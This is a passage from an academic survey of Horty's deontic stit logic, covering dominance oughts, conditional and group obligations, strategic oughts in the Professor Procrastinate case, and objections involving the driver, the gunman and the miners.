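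Horty presented the restriction to agents as a first approximation and acknowledged that it leaves out nature and the later choices of other people. One repair is to treat rain as a background state too, provided that the farmer's choice does not affect it. This works for the weather but not for a coin that nobody tosses unless α bets. On the histories where α keeps her money, the coin lands neither heads nor tails, so there are no matching cases to compare.

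### Infinitely many actions

The clause for ⊙ given above makes sense only if the agent has at least one optimal action. She always does if she has finitely many actions. Suppose we start with any action and keep moving to one that dominates it, whenever there is one. We never return to an earlier action, because dominance is transitive and no action dominates itself. Since there are finitely many actions, we eventually reach one that nothing dominates.

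When an agent has infinitely many actions available, there may be no optimal one. Suppose α can name any whole number, and a rich friend will give that many dollars to a hospital. Naming any number is worse than naming the next one, so no action is optimal. The statement "every optimal action guarantees A" is then trivially true, whatever A is. If this statement defined what α ought to do, it would follow that she ought to name 7 and also that she ought not to name it.

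Horty's general clause avoids this by not mentioning optimal actions. ⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if, for every available action K that does not guarantee A, there is an available action K′ such that:

1. K′ dominates K;
2. K′ guarantees A; and
3. every available action K″ with K′ ≼ K″ also guarantees A.

Now α ought to name a number above 1,000, since 1,001 is better than any number that is 1,000 or less, and everything at least as good as 1,001 is also above 1,000. The same reasoning applies to a million and to every other number. She can satisfy any finite list of these obligations but not all of them together, which seems to describe her situation accurately.

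In his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha gives what he presents as a rough summary of the definition, with only the first two conditions. The hospital example shows the effect of the third condition. Without it, α ought to name an even number, because for every odd number there is a higher even one. By the same argument, she also ought to name an odd number. With the third condition she has neither obligation, because there are always higher numbers of the other kind.

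The second condition is needed because, as McNamara found, an action does not count as at least as good as itself if its histories differ in value within a background state. If K′ always counted as at least as good as itself, the third condition would cover it and the second would be unnecessary.

With finitely many actions, the general clause is equivalent to the simple one. In one direction, if the general clause holds, any action that does not guarantee A is dominated by another action and so is not optimal. Every optimal action therefore guarantees A.

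For the other direction, suppose every optimal action guarantees A, and let K be an action that does not guarantee A. Then K is not optimal, and moving repeatedly to a dominating action leads from K to an optimal action K′ that dominates it. Since K′ is optimal, it guarantees A, so the first two conditions hold. For the third, suppose K′ ≼ K″. Because K′ is optimal, K″ does not dominate it, so K″ ≼ K′ as well. Any action that dominated K″ would then also dominate K′, which is impossible. So K″ is optimal too and guarantees A.

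Only this second half of the proof uses the assumption that there are finitely many actions. The assumption lets one find the optimal actions first and then determine every obligation from them. It also makes the logic of the operator easy to derive. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt it for their self-driving cars.

### The logic of the dominance ought

Take all the histories that lie in α's optimal actions at m and call them the optimal histories. If she has finitely many actions, ⊙[α cstit: A] is true exactly when A is true on every optimal history. This has the same form as the clause for O in standard deontic logic, with the optimal histories in place of the acceptable worlds. There is always at least one of them, so the principles of SDL carry over:

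- ⊙[α cstit: A → B] → (⊙[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: B]). If A → B and A both hold on all the optimal histories, so does B.
- ⊙[α cstit: A] → ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. A and ¬A cannot both hold on an optimal history.
- If A is a theorem, so is ⊙[α cstit: A]. A theorem holds on every history, and therefore on the optimal ones.

Horty defines ⊙[α cstit: A] as a unit, so there is in effect one operator for each agent. The notation is a little misleading because it looks like an operator ⊙ applied to a stit formula, in the way that O[α cstit: A] is O applied to one. Putting a second cstit inside, as in ⊙[α cstit: [α cstit: A]], makes no difference, since an action that guarantees A also guarantees that the agent sees to it that A.

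The clause mentions a history on its left-hand side but does not use it on the right. What an agent ought to do therefore depends only on the moment:

⊙[α cstit: A] → □⊙[α cstit: A], and ¬⊙[α cstit: A] → □¬⊙[α cstit: A].

On the histories where the farmer sows the old seed, it is still true at the moment of choice that she ought to sow the new seed. Otherwise we could not say that she did something she ought not to have done. What the neighbour actually does with his dam doesn't change what she ought to do either.

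If A is settled, every action guarantees it, so □A → ⊙[α cstit: A]. If α ought to see to it that A, some optimal action guarantees A, so α is able to see to it that A. Inheritance also holds, which gives rise to Ross's paradox about the letter.

The second SDL principle above rules out conflicting obligations for a single agent. Suppose α has promised to meet two people at the same hour in different towns. Keeping either promise has a value of 5 and breaking both has a value of 0. Then she has two optimal actions, and she ought to see to it that she meets one person or the other. She has no obligation to meet either person in particular, so no conflict arises. Anyone who thinks she wrongs the person she doesn't meet will find this account incomplete.

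Obligations of different agents can't conflict either, as McNamara mentions. Suppose α ought to see to it that A and β ought to see to it that ¬A. By the independence of agents, any optimal action of α shares a history with any optimal action of β, and A would have to be both true and false on that history. This argument doesn't depend on the values, so it would still work if each agent had its own, as Bartha suggests. Two chess players may each want to win, but the definition can't imply that each ought to see to it that they win, because they can't both be able to guarantee a win.

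The gamble and the full barn show that "α ought to see to it that A" does not imply "it ought to be that α sees to it that A", and that the converse also fails. But if α ought to see to it that A, it cannot be that ¬A ought to be the case, at least when there are finitely many actions and some history is best. To see why, let h be a best history that lies in action K and background state S. If K is optimal, h itself lies in an optimal action. If K is not optimal, some optimal action K′ dominates it, so every history in K′ ∩ S is at least as good as h and is therefore also best. Either way, some best history lies in an optimal action. A is true on that history, so ¬A does not hold on all the best histories.

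### Permission

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define permission as the dual of the dominance ought:

P[α cstit: A] if and only if ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A].

This is permission in the weak sense that no obligation rules A out. With finitely many actions, it holds when A is true on at least one optimal history. The gambler is permitted to gamble and also permitted to keep her money, while the farmer is not permitted to sow the old seed. Whatever an agent ought to see to is also permitted, by the second SDL principle, and for any A, the agent has permission for A or for ¬A.

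P[α cstit: A] means only that α may act in a way that leaves A open. This is weaker than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's intuitive explanation, that α can ensure A without violating any obligation. Let W again be "α wins the bet". Gambling is optimal and leads to a win on one of its histories, so P[α cstit: W] is true, even though α cannot ensure that she wins.

The stronger notion needs a second cstit:

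P[α cstit: [α cstit: A]].

This formula is true exactly when some optimal action guarantees A, and it is false of winning the bet. So the extra operator makes a considerable difference to what an agent may do, though none to what she ought to do. If a designer wants to permit a machine to bring something about, the second formula is the one to use.

As in the example of Jane's candle, prohibition has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is now ⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. The weaker form, ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]], holds when none of α's optimal actions guarantees A. Jane's two obligations as a stranger to your family take the weaker form, and both hold if all of her optimal actions leave open whether the child is punished.

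### Excluding what is settled

Because □A implies ⊙[α cstit: A], the farmer has the strange obligation to see to it that twice two is four and, if last year's harvest was poor, that it was poor. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) notes that Georg Henrik von Wright already treated "no vacuous obligations" as a central principle of deontic logic. It also formulates a principle it calls "ought implies violability", which says that something is obligatory only if it can be false.

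The principle fails for the dominance ought over cstit but holds if the deliberative operator takes its place. Since α has at least one optimal action when her actions are finite in number, the result amounts to adding one condition:

⊙[α dstit: A] if and only if ⊙[α cstit: A] and ¬□A.

An agent can always violate an obligation of this kind. If A is not settled, it is false on some history, and the action that contains this history does not guarantee A. An agent also has no deliberative obligations when all her actions are optimal, because whatever they all guarantee is true on every history through the moment and is therefore settled. So α has no deliberative obligations in the gamble, which is a neater result than under the Chellas version, where α still ought to see to it that two times two is four.

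Some of standard deontic logic is lost in exchange.

| Principle | Ought over cstit | Ought over dstit |
|---|---|---|
| If A is a theorem, A ought to hold | valid | fails |
| If A → B and A ought to hold, so ought B | valid | valid |
| A and ¬A never both ought to hold | valid | valid |
| If A ought to hold and □(A → B), then B ought to hold | valid | fails |
| If A is settled, A ought to hold | valid | fails |

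The first and last rows fail because the new condition excludes everything settled, and theorems are always settled. The second row still holds, though this is less obvious. Suppose that α has deliberative obligations to see to A → B and to A. Then B holds on all the optimal histories, so we only need to check that B is not settled. Since A → B is not settled, A is true and B is false on some history. So B is not settled, and α has a deliberative obligation to see to it.

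Inheritance fails because B may be settled when A is not. This helps with the paradox about the nurse. If she ought to bandage an injured man, it does not follow that she ought to see to it that there is an injured man, since that is already settled. But Ross's inference, the other old paradox, still holds in the ordinary case. The sender could leave the letter in a drawer, so it is not settled that he posts it or burns it. If he ought to post it, then he ought to see to it that he posts it or burns it.

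In standard deontic logic, an obligation to see to A and B always implies an obligation to see to each. This inference also fails here. The nurse ought to see to it that there is an injured man and that he is bandaged, but she has no obligation to see to it that there is an injured man. Obligations can still be combined, so if she ought to see to A and ought to see to B, she ought to see to both together.

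The Chellas version again has the simpler logic, as *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) notes. But the choice makes little difference, because an agent ought to see to it that A in the Chellas sense exactly when either she ought to do so in the deliberative sense or A is already settled.

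## 2001: conditions, groups and plans over time

Horty's definition compares the actions open to one agent at one moment, over every history that is still possible. In the last three chapters of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, he restricts this comparison to histories that meet some condition, applies it to the joint actions of groups, and extends it to plans that take several moments to carry out.

### Conditional oughts

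Many obligations depend on a condition, and Chisholm's 1963 puzzle shows why the ordinary conditional → expresses them badly. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He stays at home. The story seems consistent, but suppose we write the two conditional duties as O(G → T) and ¬G → O¬T, where G is "he goes" and T is "he tells them". SDL then implies both OT, because he ought to go, and O¬T, because he doesn't go.

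One response, which Pigozzi and van der Torre trace to the 1960s, was to make the "ought" operator conditional. A ought to be the case given B if A holds in the best worlds where B holds. The man's two duties then no longer clash, because in the best world of all he goes and tells his neighbours, while in the best of the worlds where he stays at home he doesn't tell them.

Horty treats actions the same way. Suppose the farmer α has another field below β's dam. She can plant rice, which needs water, plant millet, which flooding would kill, or leave the field as pasture.

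| | β releases water | β holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| α plants rice | 10 | 0 |
| α plants millet | 0 | 10 |
| α leaves pasture | 6 | 6 |

No action dominates another, so all three are optimal and α has no obligation to choose any of them. But if β releases the water, rice is clearly best. To find the actions that are optimal given a condition B:

1. Keep only the actions that contain at least one history on which B is true.
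2. Remove from these actions every history on which B is false.
3. Compare what is left within each background state, as before. An action is optimal given B if no other remaining action dominates it.

With finitely many actions, the conditional ought is then:

⊙([α cstit: A]/B) is true at m/h if and only if every action of α that is optimal given B guarantees A.

Let W be "β releases water" and R be "α plants rice". Given W, the three actions are worth 10, 0 and 6, so ⊙([α cstit: R]/W) is true. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later used this operator to state conditional duties of self-driving cars.

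The comparison is easiest to interpret when B is about what other agents do, as it is here. Other conditions may rule out every history that belongs to both an action and some background state, so that the action has no outcomes to compare in that state.

The conditional ought ⊙([α cstit: R]/W) differs from W → ⊙[α cstit: R], or "if β releases the water, α ought to plant rice". On the histories where β releases the water, the conditional ought is true but the arrow formula is false. W is true on those histories, but it is false that α ought to plant rice, because all three of her actions are optimal at that moment whatever β does. On the other histories, the arrow formula is true only because W is false, and "if β releases the water, α ought to leave the field as pasture" is true there for the same reason.

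The arrow also does not express a conditional ought when it holds on every history. What α ought to do, in the dominance sense, is the same on every history through m, so W → ⊙[α cstit: R] can hold on all of them only if W is impossible or α ought to plant rice anyway. The conditional ought does yield an unconditional one when W is settled, because there are no histories to remove. But if α could wait until β had acted, she would face a different problem, because she would be choosing at a later moment.

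### Two arguments by cases

With conditional oughts in the language, one can ask exactly which arguments by cases are valid. *Agency and Deontic Logic* distinguishes an "action argument" from an "ought argument". The action argument concludes that an action is optimal from the premises that it is optimal given B and optimal given ¬B. The ought argument concludes that α ought to see to it that A because she ought to do so given B and also given ¬B:

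From ⊙([α cstit: A]/B) and ⊙([α cstit: A]/¬B), infer ⊙[α cstit: A].

The action argument is valid if B depends only on the choices of others. If some action K′ dominated K overall, it would be at least as good as K in every background state and better in at least one. B either holds or fails in that state, so K′ would also dominate K given B or given ¬B.

The ought argument is invalid, though it looks just as good. McNamara, in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, says that many people accept the form of sure-thing reasoning that Horty rejects here. The field is a counterexample. Let C be "α plants a crop". If β releases the water, α ought to see to it that C, by planting rice, and if he holds it back, she ought to do so by planting millet. It doesn't follow that she ought to see to it that C, since pasture is also optimal.

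This result seems right, since if the two cases were equally likely, either crop would be worth 5 on average and the pasture 6. The argument fails because "plant a crop" covers two different actions, each optimal in only one case, and α has to choose before she knows which case she is in. If the same action were the only optimal one in both cases, it would dominate all the others and the conclusion would follow.

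The argument fails in another way for the student who reasoned that he should slack off because he would either pass or fail. His two conditional oughts, to slack off if he will pass and to slack off if he will fail, are both true. But he has no obligation to slack off, because passing depends partly on his own choice.

### Judging by what the others in fact do

Horty also uses conditional optimality to state the more familiar kind of act utilitarianism, which he calls orthodox act utilitarianism. On this view, the right action is the one that does best in the agent's actual circumstances. At m/h, those circumstances are the background state that contains h, which is the combination of actions the other agents perform. α ought at m/h to see to it that A if every action that is optimal given that state guarantees A.

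In Horty's example, two drivers are heading towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to communicate. Each must either swerve or continue, and there is only one direction in which to swerve. They avoid a collision (value 1) only if exactly one of them swerves.

| | β swerves | β continues |
|---|---|---|
| α swerves | 0 | 1 |
| α continues | 1 | 0 |
| Orthodox verdict | α ought to continue | α ought to swerve |
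| Dominance verdict | α has no obligation to do either | α has no obligation to do either |

Unlike the dominance ought, the orthodox ought can vary between histories through the same moment. *Pigozzi and van der Torre* describe the orthodox ought as looking back on the event and the dominance ought as looking forward. After a collision in which both drivers continued, α may say that he ought to have swerved. He may well regret his choice, but on the dominance view he isn't to blame, because either choice could have led to a collision.

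McNamara thinks this distinction may explain why people waver over cases of moral luck, where the right action seems to depend on what others independently chose. That is plausible for the drivers. But the orthodox ought is much less attractive as a guide for someone who still has to decide. In the farmer's field, planting rice is best if β releases the water, and planting millet is best if he doesn't. So on every history, the orthodox view implies that α ought to plant a crop and acts wrongly if she leaves the pasture. But pasture is the only choice that doesn't risk getting nothing, and a sensible farmer might well choose it.

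The orthodox view is sometimes more lenient than the dominance view. If the farmer's barn is so small that her choice of seed matters only in a dry year, she still ought to sow the new seed in the dominance sense, but on the orthodox view she does nothing wrong by sowing the old seed if β releases the water.

The orthodox view also treats luck differently depending on where it comes from. Suppose α gambles and loses. If another person's simultaneous choice decided the bet, the orthodox view implies that she ought to have kept her money. If a coin decided it, there was only one background state, and the orthodox and dominance views both imply that she had no obligation either way. The difference arises because Horty restricts background states to the choices of agents. It is hard to see why the source of the luck should matter to her.

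### What a group ought to do

*Group Oughts* (Horty 2001) applies the dominance test to groups with very little change. A group's action consists of one action by each member, and contains the histories that lie in all of those actions. The independence of agents ensures that there is always at least one such history. The background states for the group are the combined actions of everyone outside it. The group ought to see to it that A if all its optimal actions guarantee A.

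Suppose α and β are in separate rooms, each with a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0.

| | β pushes | β doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| α pushes | 10 | 0 |
| α doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

The pair has four actions and, since nobody else is involved, only one background state. Pushing both buttons is worth 10 and dominates the other three actions, so the pair ought to see to it that both push. For α alone there are two background states, because β may or may not push. Pushing is better if he does and worse if he doesn't, so both of her actions are optimal and she has no obligation to push. The same goes for β, so neither member ought to push, even though the pair ought to see to it that both do.

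*Utilitarianism and co-operation* (1980), by Regan, made cases of this kind well known. Regan wanted to "dissolve a contradiction" that earlier writers had seemed to find in utilitarianism. Those writers had asked whether a group acts rightly whenever each of its members does. In the button case, the pair can fail to act rightly even though each member does, on either of Horty's views. If neither pushes, each does the best thing given what the other does, so each acts rightly in the orthodox sense, but the pair gets 6 when it could have had 10. In the dominance sense, each acts rightly even when only one pushes and they get nothing.

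Bartha's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* singles out Horty's proof that if a group acts rightly in the orthodox sense, so does each member. This holds because if a member could have done better while everyone else acted as they did, the group could have done better by making that one change.

This does not hold for the dominance view. In the example where the barn holds only 5 tonnes, the farmer and her neighbour fill it if he releases the water and she sows the old seed. The pair then acts rightly, even though she had an obligation of her own to sow the new seed. According to McNamara, Horty shows that certain older arguments about groups, by Regan and by Frank Jackson, are sound on the orthodox view but not on the dominance view.

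The individual and group levels are still connected. When there are finitely many actions and one member's part in an optimal group action is not individually optimal, one of her optimal actions dominates it. If she performs that action instead, the result is at least as good whatever outsiders do, so the new group action is also optimal. In the barn case, replacing the old seed with the new one still leaves the barn full.

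A group's obligation can therefore never conflict with a member's. Some optimal action of the pair includes an optimal action of α's. If the pair ought to see to it that A and α ought to see to it that ¬A, that action would make A both true and false, which is impossible. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) prove the corresponding result for their own logic of group action in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*. Their logic draws on Horty's but classifies combinations of actions only as ideal or not ideal.

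The same substitution shows that dominance act utilitarianism can agree with a form of rule utilitarianism on which, roughly, an agent acts rightly by doing her part in a best pattern of action for everybody. In the button case, pushing is right on both theories, although the rule utilitarian view requires α to push and the dominance view only permits it. More generally, Bartha reports Horty's result that, for plausible versions of act and rule utilitarianism, if each theory classifies some action as right, then at least one action is right on both.

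Bartha also thinks these results come too easily, because they assume that every agent gives a history the same value. This rules out a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each person does better by acting in a way that leaves everybody worse off if they all do it. The button case is a failure of coordination between people who want the same thing. If values differed between agents, a group could act well while its members acted against their own interests, and the proof that right group actions consist of right individual actions would fail.

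### From the group's duty to its members' duties

The button case shows that "α and β together ought to see to it that A" does not imply "α ought to see to it that A, and β ought to see to it that A". In work that *Tamminga and Hindriks* discuss, Holly Lawford-Smith compared this inference with the one from "α ought to see to it that A and B" to "α ought to see to it that A, and α ought to see to it that B". She took both to distribute "ought" over a conjunction, and because she rejected the inference about groups, she questioned the general principle. But the "and" in "α and β together" joins two agents, not two statements, and the inference about one agent is valid for the dominance ought.

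Tamminga and Hindriks propose that α has a different kind of duty, which they call a member obligation. She has no individual obligation to push, but as a member of the pair she ought to help it fulfil its obligation, and this means pushing. They model shared intentions as plans that all the members have adopted. Because a member obligation presupposes a collective one, they conclude that collective obligations don't reduce to individual ones.

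This explains why it seems wrong to excuse α completely. But it doesn't tell her what to do if she doesn't know whether β will push, since fulfilling her member obligation leads to the worst result if β doesn't push. Regan's own solution, cooperative utilitarianism, deals with this more directly. Under it, each agent should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. This requires agents to know something about each other's attitudes, which Horty's models do not represent.

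Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, applies Horty's definitions to a more realistic case devised by Felix Pinkert. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Waste from either factory alone would kill the fish that 100 people depend on. If only one owner produces cleanly, that factory goes out of business and its 100 workers lose their livelihoods. So 300 people keep their livelihoods if both owners produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute and 100 if only one pollutes. The pair ought to produce cleanly, but neither owner is individually obliged to. On the orthodox view, if both are going to pollute, each ought to pollute.

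Many moral philosophers have hoped for what Fred Feldman called moral harmony, where a group does as well as it can if everyone in it does what they ought to do. Pinkert's case is a problem for this idea on either view. Nair finds a weaker kind of harmony in Horty's theory. If one history is better than all the others and the group can bring it about, the members' individual obligations never prevent them from doing so. Ann and Ben are each permitted to produce cleanly, as α and β are each permitted to push. But they are also permitted not to, so their individual obligations don't make the best result any more likely.

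Derek Parfit accepted that people can each act rightly while acting wrongly together. He compared rightness with strength, because people who are each weak may be strong together. On that view, the button case involves no contradiction, but α still has to decide whether to push.

### Plans and Professor Procrastinate

A person's later choices raise a similar problem. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time. If he accepts and writes the review, the result is worth 10. If he declines, someone less competent will review the book, which is worth 5. If he accepts and never writes it, the book gets no review, which is worth 0. He could write the review, but if he accepted he would keep putting it off. Should he accept?

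Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter devised this case. Horty's version also includes a history worth 4, on which Procrastinate declines but writes a review anyway. That history doesn't affect the results, so we can leave it out.

At the moment of the invitation, accepting contains histories worth 10 and 0, and declining contains one worth 5, the same values as in the gamble. Neither action dominates the other, so by the original definition Procrastinate is not obliged either to accept or to decline. But unlike α, who had no control over whether she won her bet, Procrastinate will himself decide whether to write the review.

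The original definition ignores this difference. At the moment of the invitation, neither of his actions guarantees that he will write the review, so he isn't able to see to it that he does. To account for the agent's later choice, Horty's *Strategic Oughts* (2001) defines a strategy as a function from moments to actions available at those moments. A strategy admits the histories that remain possible if the agent follows it throughout. Horty also specifies a field, the part of the tree that contains the choices under consideration. Later work on learning agents uses strategies in much the same way.

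If the field includes both the invitation and the later moment of writing, Procrastinate has three strategies:

- Accept, then write the review: 10.
- Accept, then don't write it: 0.
- Decline: 5.

Procrastinate is the only agent, and each strategy admits just one history, so his strategies are easy to compare. Accepting and then writing dominates the others and is the only optimal strategy. In the strategic sense, an agent ought to see to whatever every optimal strategy guarantees, so Procrastinate ought to accept and ought to write the review. If the field contains only the invitation, the strategic ought is the same as the original dominance ought, and he has neither obligation.

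Strategies are harder to compare when other agents are involved, because those who act later may respond to what the agent has done. Horty acknowledged that treating these complications properly might require more than his formal framework.

### Actualism and possibilism

Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, compares two tempting statements about the case, that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review and that he ought not to accept. Possibilists reject the second because they hold that what matters is what he can do. The best thing he can do is accept and then write the review, which requires accepting, so he ought to accept. Actualists hold that what he would do matters as well. If he accepted, he would not write the review, and this would lead to the worst result, so he ought to decline.

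| | Accept and write | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | ought | ought | ought not |
| Actualism | ought | ought not | ought |
| Strategic ought, both moments in the field | ought | ought | ought not |
| Dominance ought at the invitation | no obligation | no obligation | no obligation |

Actualists hold that he ought to accept and write, because the result of doing both would be worth 10, which is better than what would happen otherwise. But they deny that he ought to accept, even though accepting and writing implies accepting. As Nair points out, they must therefore reject inheritance.

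Horty's operators all obey inheritance, so no choice of values can make them yield the actualist's combination. Lou Goble's logic can yield it, since there a statement is obligatory if what would happen if it were true is better than what would happen if it were false. Nair shows that the result is coherent but has drawbacks. Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and he also ought not to accept, so he has two obligations that he cannot fulfil together. What he ought to do also depends on what he would do, even when that is up to him.

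A branching tree cannot easily express the actualist's reasoning. It contains a history on which Procrastinate accepts and writes the review, and another on which he accepts and doesn't write it. If he declines, the tree doesn't show which of these would have happened had he accepted. Horty suggested that the actualist may have in mind a conditional ought, that Procrastinate ought to decline given that he doesn't write the review. This is true by the definition of the conditional ought, which excludes the histories on which he writes. The remaining histories have a value of 0 if he accepts and 5 if he declines. But Nair replies that possibilists can agree with this conditional ought, so it cannot be what the two sides disagree about.

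Possibilists object that actualism lets Procrastinate use his own laziness as an excuse. They argue that if I refuse to push a button that would make everyone happier, my refusal doesn't cancel my duty to push it. Actualists can answer that following the possibilist's advice would leave the book without a review, and that a colleague who knew Procrastinate well would tell him to decline.

Nair suggests deciding between them by asking whether Procrastinate's present intentions control what he does later, an approach based on work by Holly Smith that Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross developed further. If he would accept and write the review provided he now formed the intention to do so, his later failure is no excuse, the field should include the moment of writing, and he ought to accept. But if he would put the review off however firmly he now intended to write it, the field should contain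 only the invitation.

This gives the choice of field a purpose, which Horty had left open. But it doesn't fully reconcile his theory with the view of Smith and the others, who hold that Procrastinate ought to decline when he cannot now control his later self. By Horty's definition, he may still accept, because the history on which he writes the review remains in the tree and keeps its value of 10.

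## 2002 to 2014: does the definition yield too few obligations?

Under Horty's original definition, Professor Procrastinate may accept or decline, and the gambler may bet or keep her money. These results are tolerable because both cases are hard. But McNamara argues in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* that the same reasoning removes obligations that nobody doubts.

### The driver

Suppose α has promised to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. Another motorist, β, could run a red light and kill her. The outcome has value 10 if α keeps her promise, 5 if she stays at home and 0 if she dies.

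| | β stops at the lights | β runs the lights |
|---|---|---|
| α drives | 10 | 0 |
| α stays at home | 5 | 5 |

Driving is better if β stops and worse if he doesn't, so both of α's actions are optimal and she has no obligation to drive. Since other people can nearly always ruin what we do, McNamara concludes that there will be "far too few dominance oughts".

Two parts of the definition contribute to this. Dominance lets α stay at home because of a danger she would normally ignore. The definition also requires a guarantee. Even if driving were her only optimal action, it would not guarantee that she arrives, so she would be obliged to drive but not to see to it that she keeps her appointment. Ranking the actions differently could restore the duty to drive, but not the duty to arrive as long as the definition requires a guarantee. Albert is in the same position, since he ought to do his best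 but has no obligation to win the medal. The result seemed right in his case, but it is harder to accept here because α promised to be there, not just to set off.

McNamara accepts that Horty may be right about someone who has no idea what others will do. Ordinary drivers know more than that, though they seldom know numerical probabilities. He thinks they must be relying on something stronger than dominance, or on something different altogether, but not on expected value. He does not say what it is, and he regards finding it as a problem for decision theory in general.

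Horty's conditional ought captures part of what drivers think, namely that α ought to drive given that β stops. But α has to set off before she knows what β will do, so she needs a reason to disregard the case in which β does not stop.

### Trusting other agents

Horty's definition may yield too few obligations because it does not let agents trust each other to avoid dominated actions. *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (Bentzen 2011) extends the definition to allow this trust. In its first example, a villain is holding up a victim, who can resist or stay passive, and a hero can help or stay away. The numbers assigned to the results only rank them.

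| | Victim resists | Victim stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| Hero helps | 4 | 3 |
| Hero stays away | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the victim does, the hero does better by helping, so he ought to help. The victim has no such argument, because resisting is better if the hero helps and worse if he doesn't. But if the victim trusts the hero to do what he ought, the victim can ignore the bottom row. Resisting is then worth 4 and staying passive 3, so the victim ought to resist.

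Bentzen gives each ought a level of trust. At level 1, the obligations are Horty's. At level 2, we delete every agent's dominated actions and compare the remaining ones. At level 3, we delete dominated actions again from those that remain, and so on. His other example needs all three levels. A doctor must fetch medicine from town and can walk, go by boat or give up the journey, while a guide decides whether to join her.

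| | Guide helps | Guide stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor walks | 5 | 4 |
| Doctor goes by boat | 6 | 3 |
| Doctor stays at home | 1 | 2 |

At level 1, the doctor ought not to stay at home, but the guide has no obligation, since helping would be pointless if she stayed. At level 2, he can rely on her to travel, so he ought to help. At level 3, she ought to go by boat because she can rely on his help, which requires her to trust him and to trust him to trust her.

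Bentzen proves that moving to a higher level never removes an obligation or adds one that conflicts with an earlier one. If there are finitely many actions, the deletions eventually stop.

This restores the duty of McNamara's driver, α. If β runs the lights, α dies if she drives and is unaffected if she stays at home, so stopping dominates running the lights for β. Once we delete the right-hand column, where β runs the lights, driving is worth 10 and staying at home 5, so at level 2 α ought to drive. She still has no obligation to arrive, because Bentzen checks what her action guarantees in the original model, where β may still run the lights.

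But suppose β would save a little time by running the lights when the road is empty, so that the bottom right-hand cell is worth 6. Running the lights is then no longer dominated, so no action is deleted and α's duty disappears again. Real motorists often have some small reason to run a light but predictably don't, and trust of this kind doesn't cover those cases. As Bentzen points out, it also doesn't help the two friends deciding whether to go into town, because neither of them has a dominated action.

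### The gunman

In McNamara's example, a gunman shoots you but does not, in the stit sense, see to it that the bullet hits you, because a gust of wind could have deflected it. This raises the question of whether he also escapes obligation.

He doesn't, at least in the simplest model. Let the value be 0 if the bullet hits you and 10 if you are unharmed. Firing leads to 0 or 10, and not firing leads to 10. Not firing is at least as good as firing, since 10 ≥ 0 and 10 ≥ 10, but the reverse is false because firing can lead to 0. So not firing dominates, and he ought to see to it that he does not fire and that he does not hit you. He violates both obligations as soon as he pulls the trigger, even if the wind makes the bullet miss.

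That leaves the question of blame for the hit itself. In his earlier thesis, Bentzen describes a case in which a man called Black connects a gun to a random number generator. Jones could pull the plug but doesn't, the gun goes off, and Peter dies. Nothing Jones did guaranteed the death, but another action open to him would have prevented it, and Bentzen calls him negatively responsible. The gunman is negatively responsible in the same way, so he is not free of blame. But a bystander who could have knocked the gun out of his hand is also negatively responsible, and most people would want to distinguish the two.

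A trivial benefit can also cancel the serious duty not to fire. Suppose the gunman enjoys shooting, so that a miss is worth 11. Firing now leads to 0 or 11, neither action dominates the other, and he is permitted to fire. A trivial cost can cancel a duty to rescue in the same way. Suppose a lifeguard can throw a rope to a drowning swimmer, but the wind may carry it away. If throwing it is a slight nuisance, the values might be 9 if it reaches the swimmer, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 for doing nothing. Again neither action dominates, so the lifeguard has no obligation to throw the rope. Both duties disappear because the definition ignores how likely the wind is to interfere.

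### The miners

A case that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made well known in 2010 raises the problem without involving a careless motorist or a gunman. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is about to flood the mine, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other and drowns anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner dies. The table gives the number of miners who survive.

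| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Horty's ordering gives a different result:

1. Blocking neither is at least as good as blocking A only if 9 ≥ 10, which is false.
2. Blocking A is at least as good as blocking neither only if 0 ≥ 9, which is also false.
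3. The same comparisons fail for B.
4. Blocking A is at least as good as blocking B only if 0 ≥ 10, and so is blocking B compared with blocking A.

No action dominates another, so all three are optimal and the rescuers have no obligation to choose any particular one. Treating the two columns as background states makes no difference, because each action still does worse than each of the others in one column.

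Philosophers mostly discuss the case as a puzzle about conditionals. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block A or we ought to block B. This contradicts the verdict that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane responded by giving up modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q". *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2025) also treats that rule as invalid. Horty's theory avoids the contradiction while giving up less. His conditional oughts to block A and to block B are both true, but neither yields an unconditional ought while the miners' location is open. However, his theory does not yield the obligation to block neither.

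The table does not show that the miners are already in one of the shafts, and in a branching tree the past is settled. If they are in A, no history through the present moment has them in B, so only the left-hand column remains. Blocking A is then the only optimal action, so by Horty's definition the rescuers ought to block A, although they cannot knowingly act on this obligation. All three actions are optimal only if the columns represent what the rescuers consider possible, or if the miners are choosing at this moment which shaft to run into.

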